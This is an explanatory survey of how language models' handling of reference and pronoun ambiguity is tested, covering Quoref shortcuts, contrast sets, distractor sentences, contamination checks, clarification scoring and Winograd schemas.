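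Two things differ between the sets. The new one has a smaller share of easy questions, and TASE also scores lower within each group. To separate the two effects, one can combine the new scores with Quoref's shares:

0.507 × 89.04 + 0.493 × 54.15 = 71.84

The lower scores within the groups therefore account for 84.05 − 71.84 = 12.2 points of the drop, and the changed mix accounts for the other 5.4. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. Combining the old scores with the new shares gives 80.69, which attributes 3.4 points to the mix and 14.2 to the lower scores. Either way, having fewer questions with this shortcut explains less than a third of the drop.

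Most of the rest comes from the questions that the short-distance model could not answer, where F1 fell by nearly 19 points. One possible reason is that the new questions use passages with many names, so each reference has more candidates. Quoref's harder half may contain other shortcuts, such as naming the protagonist. Or the student may have worded questions and chosen answers differently from Quoref's workers, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to reference. This group contains only about 130 questions, so its F1 of 54 could be off by eight points in either direction.

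Training TASE on the converted questions before training it on Quoref raised its score on the new questions from 66.48 to 73.01, recovering a little over a third of the drop. The gain was 7.5 points on the questions that the short-distance model got wrong and 4.7 on those it got right. At least part of the drop seems to come from difficulty with reference, because practice on Bible passages and phone calls would hardly have helped if the student's wording were the only problem. On Quoref's own harder group, the same training added only 0.6 points.

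### Small edits that change the answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) proposes a check that doesn't require guessing which shortcut a model uses. A contrast set is a group of nearly identical items whose answers differ. In one Quoref passage, the secret agent Matt Helm has to stop "the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who has the gadgets. The edited passage reads "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", and the intended answer changes from Helm to Tung-Tze. The most frequent name and the sentence most similar to the question are the same in both versions, so a model that relies on either cue will give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong.

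Researchers who knew the datasets well wrote the edits, usually in one to three minutes each. For Quoref they made 700 edited questions in 415 sets. XLNet's F1 fell from 70.5 on the original test to 55.4 on the edited questions. It answered every question correctly, including the original, in only 29.9% of the sets.

That last figure, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues call consistency, is less alarming than it looks, because a set has 2.7 questions on average, counting the original. A model that got 65% of questions right, with randomly scattered errors, would answer every question correctly in only about a third of such sets.

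The edited questions are also harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on Quoref, their score fell from 95.2 on the original questions to 88.4 on the edited ones, the largest drop in the four datasets they tried. The Matt Helm passage suggests why, since a careful reader could take either man to be the armed one in both versions. So perhaps seven of the 15 points XLNet lost come from less clear questions. Later models lost fewer points. When Wu, Moosavi and colleagues tested TASE, it scored 84.7 on Quoref's test questions and 73.4 on the contrast sets, or 77.4 if it had trained on converted questions first.

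Gardner, Basmova and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that a model has not learned the distinction, but a model that passes may succeed only on the edits that somebody thought of writing. Even so, for a small new test of a chat model, this check probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because it requires no training. The tester writes each passage in two versions with different antecedents and gives credit only if the model answers both correctly.

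### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, kept the right answer and added a misleading sentence to the end of the passage. Their example is the SQuAD question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" The method has four steps:

1. Change the question so that it is about something else, here by replacing "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign".
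2. Choose a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine them in a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

The strictest version of the test tries up to five such sentences on each question and keeps the one that lowers the score most. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, it lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because taking the worst of up to five answers counts a careless slip on any of them. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, a drop of 3.4 points, while the sixteen models averaged 46.6, a drop of almost 29.

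Jia and Liang put their distracting sentences at the end partly because a sentence in the middle might break the passage's coreference links. A reference test can do the same. For the passage about Declan and the van thieves, a tester could add "Later, Brendan gets into a fight with two bouncers" at the end. The answer stays the same, but the new sentence shares more words with the question than "Declan fights them" does, so it will attract a model that only matches words.

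All sixteen models came out before BERT, and the size of the drop also depends heavily on how misleading the sentences are. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD's passages with other versions of the same paragraphs from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only questions whose answers were still in the text. Fine-tuned BERT-like models lost at most 3.1% of their F1, and people were hardly affected. The models were more likely to fail when the edit changed the sentence containing the answer. Some of these failures carried over to prompted models, but ordinary rewording evidently hurts performance far less than a sentence written to mislead.

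### Why an adversary model is no guarantee

Quoref's adversary was meant to keep shortcuts out. Nevertheless, a model trained on single sentences could answer half of the finished questions.

The adversary could catch only the cues it had learned from SQuAD, where a passage-only model does badly and naming the main character is a poor strategy. That strategy works quite often in Quoref, but a model can learn this only from many Quoref questions, which did not exist when the adversary was trained.

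Gardner, Basmova and colleagues deliberately wrote their contrast sets without a model in the loop. They argue that using one biases the questions towards that model's particular failures, when the questions should represent the ability in general. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues used no adversarial model for their 200 questions either, and the short-distance model could answer a smaller share of them than of Quoref's.

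An adversary can still help keep out the most obvious shortcuts, but the real check comes after the questions are written. The tester removes the question or most of the passage from each item, trains a fresh model on some of the items, and sees how many of the others it can answer.

### Answers the model already knows

Most of these checks target fine-tuned models, which learn a dataset's regularities from thousands of its questions. A prompted model doesn't get that training, so it has less opportunity to learn that Quoref's answers are often protagonists. Its main shortcut is recall, because chat models are trained on much of Wikipedia, the source of Quoref's and SQuAD's passages.

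For example, a chat model that has read about Wonder Woman doesn't need Quoref's passage to know that Diana's mother is Hippolyta.

The simplest check is to give the model the question without the passage. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine prompted models on tests whose questions combine facts from several documents. GPT-4o gave exactly the right answer to 41% of the questions from HotpotQA, 35% from 2WikiMQA and 27% from MuSiQue. *SpecRead* (2026) applies the same check to questions about hardware specifications. Without the specification, the small model Ministral-3B correctly answered none of the questions of one type and three out of ten of another.

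Fang and colleagues treat correct answers given without the passage as leaked knowledge. But the model may have seen the test item, known the facts from elsewhere, or guessed, and their figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

Nobody seems to have published results for a current prompted model answering Quoref questions without the passages. The model would probably score low, which would be falsely reassuring. "Who does Declan get into a fight with?" doesn't name the film, so a model without the passage can't identify which Declan is meant. Once it has the passage, it may identify the film and answer from its training data without resolving the reference.

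A better check is to keep the passage but change what it says. *Locke's Holiday* (Søgaard, 2021) uses short texts that contradict common knowledge, such as "Washington is a number. Boston is a city." When asked what Washington is, the models answered "a city". Crowdworkers made no mistakes on the 20 handwritten texts. On 11,699 similar texts generated by a program, a RoBERTa model had an exact match score of 26.7, compared with 86.5 on SQuAD 2.0.

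However, contradicting known facts can itself lower a model's score. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, took 50 facts that ChatGPT knew and wrote a true, a contradictory and an invented version of each. In one example, Mary Wollstonecraft fights for women's rights, Wollstonecraft fights for immigrants' rights, or the invented "Zogloxians" fight for women's rights. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral did almost perfectly on the true and invented versions. On the contradictory version, GPT-3.5 scored below 70, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. In 93% of these errors, the model declined to answer, and in the other 7% it gave the real-world fact.

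A model that declines to repeat a false statement may still have understood it. The same doubt applies to another of Fang and colleagues' results, in which DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by 30% after they rewrote key parts of the passages to contradict what models have learned. Some of that drop may reflect resistance to false statements rather than dependence on memory. Using invented or unknown people avoids the problem, since the model has learned nothing about them that a passage could contradict.

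Basmov and colleagues also found that all the models they tested did much worse on hypothetical statements. If a text says only that the Zogloxians "would have fought for women's rights" in a more progressive society, a reader can't tell what they did fight for, but the models often answered "women's rights". Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the finding still matters for writing questions about reference. If a passage says that Declan would have fought the thieves if he had caught them, a model that answers that he fought the thieves has resolved "them" correctly but still gets the question wrong. Such passages are best left out or scored separately.

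*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent check. It has 12 questions on each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics. Each text also has ten versions in which invented names, dates and numbers replace the real ones. Rules keep these versions coherent, so that events stay in order and the dead and injured still add up to the number of casualties. The work took about two hours per article. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and answers, and people had to correct almost half of them.

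All nine models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on the invented versions when the questions required reasoning and the answer changed with the names and numbers. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points. On Tighidet and colleagues' extractive questions, which are the closest to SQuAD's, OLMo 3 7B Think lost 9.3 points and GPT-OSS 20B lost 7.0. When the replacement left the answer to an extractive question unchanged, they lost only 1.6 and 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

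The models rarely gave the real-world answer when they failed on an invented text, so they weren't just reciting what they remembered, and familiarity must help in some less direct way. Invented names may also be harder to keep apart or reproduce. For a test of reference, ordinary names that don't belong to anybody well known, like Mark or Susan, are probably a better replacement than invented ones.

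### Background knowledge that a reader needs

A tester can't remove all background knowledge, because resolving references often depends on it. The question about Arieh's wife, for example, requires a rough knowledge of how families work. *The KITMUS Test* (Arodi, Pömsl and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to control this knowledge. In one of its texts, Servin is a judge and Kea is a baker. They meet at a park, and "he" is happy to relax after a long day of deciding cases in a law court. To work out that "he" is Servin, a reader needs a fact from the text (Servin's job) and a fact about the world (what judges do).

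Arodi and colleagues then varied where the second fact comes from. Some texts require the reader to know it already, others also state it, and the rest are its only possible source because the job is invented: "The work of a johumker is toncing ignaftedly." They drew the characters' names from 20,000 surnames and left out jobs that reveal a person's gender. If a model resolves the pronoun for judges but not for johumkers, it can make the link but has trouble using a fact it has only just read.

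The tests used systems built for coreference, not chat models. Many could not combine the two facts, though two systems could after training on the task. Even the best were unreliable when the text was the only source of the background fact.

Knowledge from outside the passage can also distract a model. *Correct-Detect* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1, when asked whom a pronoun referred to, sometimes named famous people or literary characters. A right answer reached through faulty reasoning is harder to notice. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the wrong entity halfway through a chain of reasoning and still got the final answer right. When a question depends on a reference, a tester can guard against this by also asking, in a separate prompt, what the anaphor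 refers to.

### Test questions seen in training

Another problem is that a chat model may well have seen the questions before, since the training and development questions of SQuAD and Quoref have been online with their answers for years. Removing the passage will detect some of this memorisation, but a model that has memorised a question together with its passage may need the passage to recall the answer.

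Evidence of how common contamination is comes mostly from other kinds of test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the researchers reworded a sample of questions to refer to things indirectly, six models' scores fell by an average of 7.0 points. Some of that loss may have come from the difficulty of understanding indirect descriptions rather than from memorization.

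Rewording gives noisy results on reading tests too. Fang and colleagues rephrased questions without changing their meaning, and Qwen3-8B's exact-match score on 2WikiMQA fell from 0.83 to 0.50. But four of the nine models did better on the rephrased questions, and Phi-4 rose from 0.63 to 0.80. On HotpotQA, seven of the nine did worse, mostly by less than 0.1.

The cleanest check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. *Data Overdose?* (2025) describes this check for pronouns. GPT-4's 94% score on WinoGrande made researchers suspect that it had seen the questions, so they wrote 44 new ones by hand, and it scored 93.2% on these. That is good evidence against heavy memorisation, although with so few questions a difference of several points could have gone unnoticed.

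There seems to be no published equivalent for reading questions about reference that compares a current chat model's answers to Quoref's questions with its answers to new questions on new passages. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues' 200 questions are new, but their passages come from Quoref, and the questions are online too. Anyone building a small test can avoid the problem by writing both the passages and the questions, and by not publishing them until testing is finished. Writing a few dozen short passages about people nobody has heard of, each in two versions, should take at most a few days.

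## Asking about references with more than one possible referent

So far each question has had one right answer. In ordinary text, a reference often has two possible referents, or one that is never named, and scoring answers against a single span works poorly in both cases.

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". Most readers take "they" to be the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared". Either version would make a good reading question, but the reference is ambiguous if the sentence ends "because they supported the mayor". The councilmen may be blocking a protest against a mayor they like, or the demonstrators may be rallying for a mayor the councilmen dislike. If the only reference answer to "Who supported the mayor?" is "the city councilmen", a model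 that guesses the councilmen gets full marks. A model that answers "either the city councilmen or the demonstrators" gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.57, although its answer is better.

Plural pronouns cause a further problem. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, discuss a text in which Tom and Dick go to a restaurant with Harry, followed by "They ate a pizza." "They" could be all three or only Tom and Dick. "Tom and Dick" is a span of the text, but no span consists of just the three names, so the format favours the reading with only two people. F1 also hardly separates the two readings, since "Tom, Dick and Harry" scores 0.86 against the reference answer "Tom and Dick".

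Sometimes a pronoun refers to someone the text doesn't name. In one of the Reddit comments in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the writer feels ignored and is sad about "seeing them post on social media". Only an earlier comment shows that "them" is a single artist. The study left out comments that stayed ambiguous even in context, so the 94.5% scored by its best model, Kimi K3, doesn't show how the model handles these.

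### SQuAD 2.0 and the missing answer

SQuAD 2.0 was an early dataset that let models decline to answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that SQuAD's paragraphs don't answer. Each paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. Its paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which is the tempting wrong answer.

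A model that declines to answer such a question gets 1 on both exact match and F1, and any other response gets 0. The models of 2018 estimated the probability that a question had no answer and declined when that probability passed a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues set each model's threshold to the value that gave the best F1 on the development questions. Nearly half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a model that always declined would have had an F1 of 48.9. The best model scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5.

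Declining to answer makes sense when the passage never names a pronoun's referent, as with the artist, but less sense when the reference is ambiguous. When Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions by type, they found reversed meanings, swapped names and impossible conditions, but had no category for questions with two good answers. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, points out that the truly unanswerable ones all rest on an invalid premise, and that denying a false premise is better than declining to answer. "Who supported the mayor?" has no false premise. If its reference answer is blank, a model that found both candidates and couldn't choose gets the same mark as one that found neither. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 has also probably had little or no practice at declining because of ambiguity.

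### Resolving a pronoun or noticing that it is ambiguous

Testing both abilities requires clear and ambiguous sentences that are otherwise alike. *AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) generates such pairs from templates based on psycholinguistic studies. In "Abby told Brittney that she hugged Courtney", "she" is Abby. If "upset" replaces "hugged", "she" could be Abby or Brittney. Crowdworkers were much less confident about the ambiguous sentences, but four of the five coreference systems tested behaved almost identically on both kinds. All five systems predate the current chat models.

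In *Correct-Detect*, Amber Shore and colleagues gave 1,930 of these sentences to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, three times each. About half of the sentences were ambiguous. The researchers measured how often a model named the intended person in the clear sentences and how often it recognised the ambiguity in the others. They varied the prompt, and they also tried two of the prompts on o3, a reasoning model. These are some of the results, in percent, with the average of the two measures added:

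| Who answered | Prompt | Clear sentences right | Ambiguity recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Five-point scale | 76.8 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | Sentence and question only | 90.3 | 3.7 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Answer "Ambiguous" if you find it so | 86.2 | 5.5 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Think step by step about whether it is ambiguous | 42.9 | 75.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | Sentence and question only | 87.7 | 22.9 | 55.3 |
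| GPT-4o | Answer "Ambiguous" if you find it so | 41.9 | 83.4 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | Wait, does the context resolve the ambiguity? | 5.2 | 99.6 | 52.4 |
| o3 | Answer "Ambiguous" if you find it so | 41.6 | 73.2 | 57.4 |

A model that always answered "ambiguous" would average 50, and none of these results is far above that. Changing the prompt mostly changes how often a model calls a sentence ambiguous, and has much less effect on its ability to tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones.

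The gap between models and people is probably smaller than it looks in the table. People could answer "probably Chloe", which Shore and colleagues counted as correct both in a clear sentence, as naming Chloe, and in an ambiguous one, as recognising the ambiguity. The prompts that mention ambiguity made the models choose between a name and "ambiguous". On the five-point scale, GPT-4o named the intended person in 79.5% of the clear sentences, slightly more often than people did. Some of the sentences classed as clear are also not very clear. In one, Matthew writes Joshua a poem "before he invited him to compose an original verse". People chose the intended person in only 67% of sentences of that type, so "ambiguous" may be a reasonable answer for them.

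Shore and colleagues suspect that the trade-off comes from training and testing that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model always does better by guessing. They predict that models would quickly learn to handle ambiguity if that changed.

### What models do when nobody mentions ambiguity

A prompt that contains the word "ambiguous" gives the model a hint that a reader of ordinary text doesn't get. Dang and colleagues compared prompts with and without such hints on two small models, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 44 sentences like "He attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it to London". Here "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train that the two now form. When asked to list every possible referent, Aya always named just one of the parts, and Qwen named both about half the time. When given a list to choose from, the models almost never chose "any of the above". But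 when asked whether "it" was ambiguous, both said yes every time.

The models weren't simply agreeing, because they called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of a set of simpler sentences. But "any of the above" is a stronger claim than "ambiguous". Someone who had ruled out the train but couldn't decide between the engine and the boxcar would call the pronoun ambiguous and still reject "any of the above". Dang and colleagues also didn't give the same prompts to people, so nobody knows how often a person would choose that answer.

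Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap with general questions such as "Who was the president?", which leaves out the year. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of search questions. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When they had to answer the questions instead, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer, which is a bad sign for reading tests, since they always include a passage.

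In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) put the ambiguity into a conversation. For example, the model sees short statements about a helicopter and a drum, and the user then asks, "Why can it fly?" Drums can't fly, so common sense is enough to tell that "it" means the helicopter. If the conversation also mentions an owl, "it" could mean either the helicopter or the owl. They wrote 52 clear conversations and 227 ambiguous ones, translated them into four other languages and tested five models. They used a model to classify the replies, and its labels matched a person's on 98% of 500 English replies.

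When a question is ambiguous, they always score a request for clarification as correct. A hedged reply ("if you mean the owl...") is correct if it mentions at least one of the things in the conversation. A plain answer is correct only if it covers both the helicopter and the owl.

All five models scored above 90% on the clear conversations. GPT-4o scored 81.1% on the ambiguous ones in English, while GPT-4o-mini scored below 13% in every language because it usually explained only one of the two possible referents. Adding "Respond in simple language" to the question lowered scores sharply. With that instruction, 97% of replies to the ambiguous questions were plain answers, and the best model, DeepSeek v3, averaged only 38.0%.

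Ellinger and Groh then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,388 pairs of better and worse replies, all about things that can fly. On ambiguous questions about other properties, such as why something is sweet, its score rose from 13.5% to 96.5%. This supports Shore and colleagues' prediction that models can learn this behaviour quickly, but less strongly than it appears to, because every question in that comparison was ambiguous. The trained model asked for clarification in 60% of its replies, and a model that always asked would score 100% under these rules, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned when to ask.

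### When people ask

People ask about ambiguous references less than one might expect. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studies 100 dialogues from a building game based on Minecraft, in which the Architect can see the target structure and gives instructions, and the Builder places the blocks. The dialogues contain 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions, mostly about the task, such as "what color blocks?" Annotators marked 40 expressions in the dialogues as having more than one possible antecedent, and only one clarification question came anywhere near any of these.

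Often the exact referent doesn't matter. When the Architect says "that's perfect", the Builder has no reason to ask what "that" is. In other cases the Builder guesses, places some blocks and asks "like that?" Guessing takes little effort in a game, but the guesses are sometimes wrong. One Builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to redo the work.

Madge and colleagues then had models reply at the same points in the dialogues. For the 16 ambiguous expressions that referred to something in the game world, they counted the questions that addressed the ambiguity. The human players had asked none, Llama 3.3 70B asked five, including one about which end of a row of blocks was "the red end", and the other models asked between zero and three. But the comparison with the human players is not like for like, because the Builder prompt told the models that they "MUST include a question" if an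 instruction might be unclear. Madge and colleagues also did not measure whether asking would have helped.

They also found that models that reason step by step asked more questions. But Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on many kinds of unanswerable and underspecified questions and found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at withholding an answer. In Shore and colleagues' study, o3 did no better than GPT-4o. Reasoning may make a model more likely to ask about ambiguity when its instructions invite questions, and more likely to settle on an answer when they don't.

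### Choosing how to score ambiguous references

The simplest change is to accept several answers. SQuAD's script already allows this, so a tester can add every reasonable reading as a reference answer. One of these answers should name both candidates, or the script will penalise the most careful reply. A high score then means that the model avoids wrong referents, but it doesn't show whether the model noticed the ambiguity, since a model that picks the councilmen without considering the alternative also gets full marks.

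Adding an "unclear" option tests whether a model recognizes that a reference is ambiguous. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, includes such questions. *Chain of Code* (2023) quotes one: "The homeowner asked the inspector if the house they had purchased was structurally sound." The options are the homeowner, the inspector and "Ambiguous". The score also depends on how unclear a reference must be before the model labels it ambiguous, and the instructions affect that. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash chose "ambiguous" too often, sometimes with good reason. For "Alex told us that they could not meet", its explanation was that "they" might be Alex or some other group. In several cases it switched to the expected answer when instructed to try to work out the antecedent first.

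One overall percentage would hide this, so it is better to write each sentence in a clear and an ambiguous version, as Yuan and colleagues did, and report the two scores separately, with the prompt. The tester should also have several people answer first, and keep an item as clear only if they agree and as ambiguous only if they disagree. "Unclear" and "the passage doesn't say" should be separate options, because they are different findings about the text.

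Scoring requests for clarification measures something else again, namely whether the model judges well when to ask. This requires a price for asking, or the best strategy is to ask every time. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, set one in a test based on shopping dialogues, in which a customer refers to an item and the model has to identify it. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, answering at once earns 2*p* − 1 points on average. Asking a question that settles the matter and then answering earns 0.9. Asking is therefore worthwhile whenever

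2*p* − 1 < 0.9, that is, *p* < 0.95

If the penalty for asking a question were 0.5, the model should ask only when *p* is below 0.75. A model's score therefore depends partly on how annoying the tester thinks questions are, so reports of results should state the penalty.

Before training for the task, Qwen2.5-7B asked questions in 51.9% of the clear cases, where none were needed, mostly offering to add something to the cart. It asked none in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. It averaged 0.486 points, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking. After training on the moves of a program that knew the right item, it asked in every ambiguous case and no clear one, and averaged 0.938. But the model received a list of the possible items, which had only one entry in clear cases, so it could tell from the list's length when to ask. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that this makes the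 decision easier than it would be for a system that has to find the candidates itself.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, GPT-5 had no such list, but it could open the Reddit thread around a comment if the comment alone wasn't enough. It opened the thread for 28 of the 34 comments that needed it, but also for 78 that didn't. When instructed to open threads sparingly, it did so for only 14 of the 34.

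Whether a request for clarification is a good answer depends on whether the ambiguity is in the question or the passage. A user who asks "Why can it fly?" knows what "it" means and can say so. But when a user asks who supported the mayor and the passage is ambiguous, asking "Which group do you mean?" wouldn't help, because the user probably doesn't know. Most reading questions are of this second kind, so a reading test should usually give full credit for naming both referents and accept requests for clarification only when the question's own wording is ambiguous.

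## Comparing the score with other measures of the same ability

A tester who has checked a set of questions for shortcuts and ambiguity still has only one measure of how well a model follows references. If the score reflects that ability, a model with a high score should also do well on other tests of it, and those tests should rank models in roughly the same order. Researchers call this agreement convergent validity. Porada concluded that tests of coreference often lack it.

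Some of the other tests also consist of questions. In others, researchers measure the probability a model assigns to a particular sentence or look for traces of a reference in the model's internal activations.

### Winograd schemas and their defeat

For about a decade, Winograd schemas were the best-known hard test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped create the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

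A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the pronoun "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The rules exclude sentences in which a simpler cue gives the answer. They exclude "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills can't be pregnant, and "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

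The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A shortcut that ignores the word that differs between the two, such as picking the nearer noun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues later applied much the same idea to reading passages in their contrast sets. But good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, wrote about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences.

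At the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems resolved 58% of 60 pronouns taken from existing texts. The organisers had planned this as a first round. In May 2019 a system scored 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and by November another had scored 90.1%. People score about 95%.

The test's creators had assumed that a system would need common sense to score this well. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong, since the successful systems showed little sign of reasoning reliably about everyday matters. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem. Some of the schemas were also flawed, since word association is enough to solve 37 of the 273. In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired.

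Schemas also cover only a small part of what pronouns do, because the referent is always named in the same sentence or the one before. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", "they" has no antecedent. Kocijan and colleagues suggest that a better test might have a system read a long document and answer questions in its own words, although the answers would be harder to score. Their proposal resembles a reading test for a chat model, but they criticize SQuAD's format because people rarely answer a question by picking out a segment of text.

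Their main argument is about common sense, and they grant that language models resolve pronouns very well. The second point matters more for testing reference, and how well the models do turned out to depend on where the pronouns come from.

### A hard test that doesn't predict an easier one

Researchers often treat success on Winograd schemas as a sign that a model can handle ordinary pronouns, because the schemas are supposed to be harder. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, call this the challenge set assumption and state it as a condition that can be tested. Let *C* be the hard set, *D* another set that tests the same ability, and U(A, C) the score of system A on *C*. For any two systems A and B, the assumption is:

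U(A, C) > U(B, C) ⟹ U(A, D) > U(B, D)

In other words, whichever system does better on the hard set should also do better on the other one.

They collected 11 datasets, six of attested pronouns (pronouns from naturally occurring text) and five of Winograd-style sentences. They converted every example to a marked pronoun with two candidate antecedents, so a system that guesses will be right half the time.

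When they compared a small version of Llama 3.1 with an older program built on hand-written rules, the assumption held. Llama was generally better on both kinds of pronoun. They then compared the 70-billion-parameter version with Maverick, a coreference system fine-tuned on OntoNotes. Llama received each item as a question with the two candidates marked, after 32 worked examples. These are the shares of correct answers, together with those of a system that combines the two. The table leaves out the eleventh dataset, which has only 80 items:

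| Dataset | Where the text comes from | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | News, conversations, web pages | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| OntoGUM | Many genres, including web forums | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| PreCo | English exams | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| ARRAU | News and conversations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GAP | Wikipedia | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| KnowRef | Forum posts altered by a program | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
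| DPR | Written for a test | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| SuperGLUE schemas | Mostly written for a test | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Original Winograd schemas | Written for a test | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WinoGrande, sentences about people | Written for a test | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Llama is 11 points ahead on the original schemas and 20 points ahead on WinoGrande, but behind on every natural text in the table. Porada and Cheung grouped KnowRef with the Winograd-style sets, but its sentences began as real forum posts, which may be why Maverick leads there too. Leaked test items can't explain the pattern, because it also appears on sets that are unlikely to have been in Llama's training data.

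Some of Maverick's lead comes from its training on OntoNotes, whose test texts share a lot of vocabulary with the training texts. Another version of Maverick, trained on PreCo, scored only 0.71 on OntoNotes, far below Llama. OntoGUM has different genres but follows the OntoNotes annotation rules. The results on PreCo and GAP are therefore better evidence, and Maverick leads by 6 points on PreCo and 11 on GAP.

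Porada and Cheung first tested a grammatical explanation, that Llama might be neglecting agreement in gender and number. Ordinary pronouns usually agree with their antecedents in these ways, whereas schemas are designed so that agreement never gives the answer. Porada and Cheung added notes to the ARRAU passages, such as a statement that the grammatical gender of "Jim" is male. Llama's accuracy was 0.86 without notes and ranged from 0.84 to 0.87 with the various notes. A note giving the right answer raised it to 0.99, so Llama could use such notes. Missing grammatical information was evidently not the main problem.

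Their other explanation, which they did not test, is that a model can solve a schema by substitution. The model can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase" and choose the more probable sentence, and language models learn to judge which text is probable in pretraining. In a novel or a news story, both names may fit the sentence about equally well, so a reader has to remember whom the passage is about.

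The combined system counts how many expressions Maverick links to the same person or thing. If there are more than two, it uses Maverick's answer, and otherwise it uses Llama's. It equals or beats both systems on every dataset except OntoNotes and KnowRef. This suggests that Llama is relatively good with people and things that a text mentions only once or twice, and Maverick with main characters. A single score doesn't show this difference, so a reading test should report separate scores for the two groups of questions.

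Porada and Cheung also tried the open question, where the model has to name the antecedent itself, as in a SQuAD-style test. The model did well on some of the Winograd-style sets but was close to chance on OntoNotes, OntoGUM, PreCo and ARRAU. They suspect it had trouble producing the phrase the annotators had marked. If so, a SQuAD-style test on natural text would have made the model look much worse than a choice between two candidates would, partly because its wording differed from the annotators'.

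### Training in step-by-step reasoning

Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, asked whether training on mathematics, code and logic also makes models better with pronouns. The study used six pairs of models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of an original model and a version distilled by DeepSeek, meaning that it was trained further on 800,000 outputs from a stronger model. Of these outputs, 600,000 were worked solutions to formal problems.

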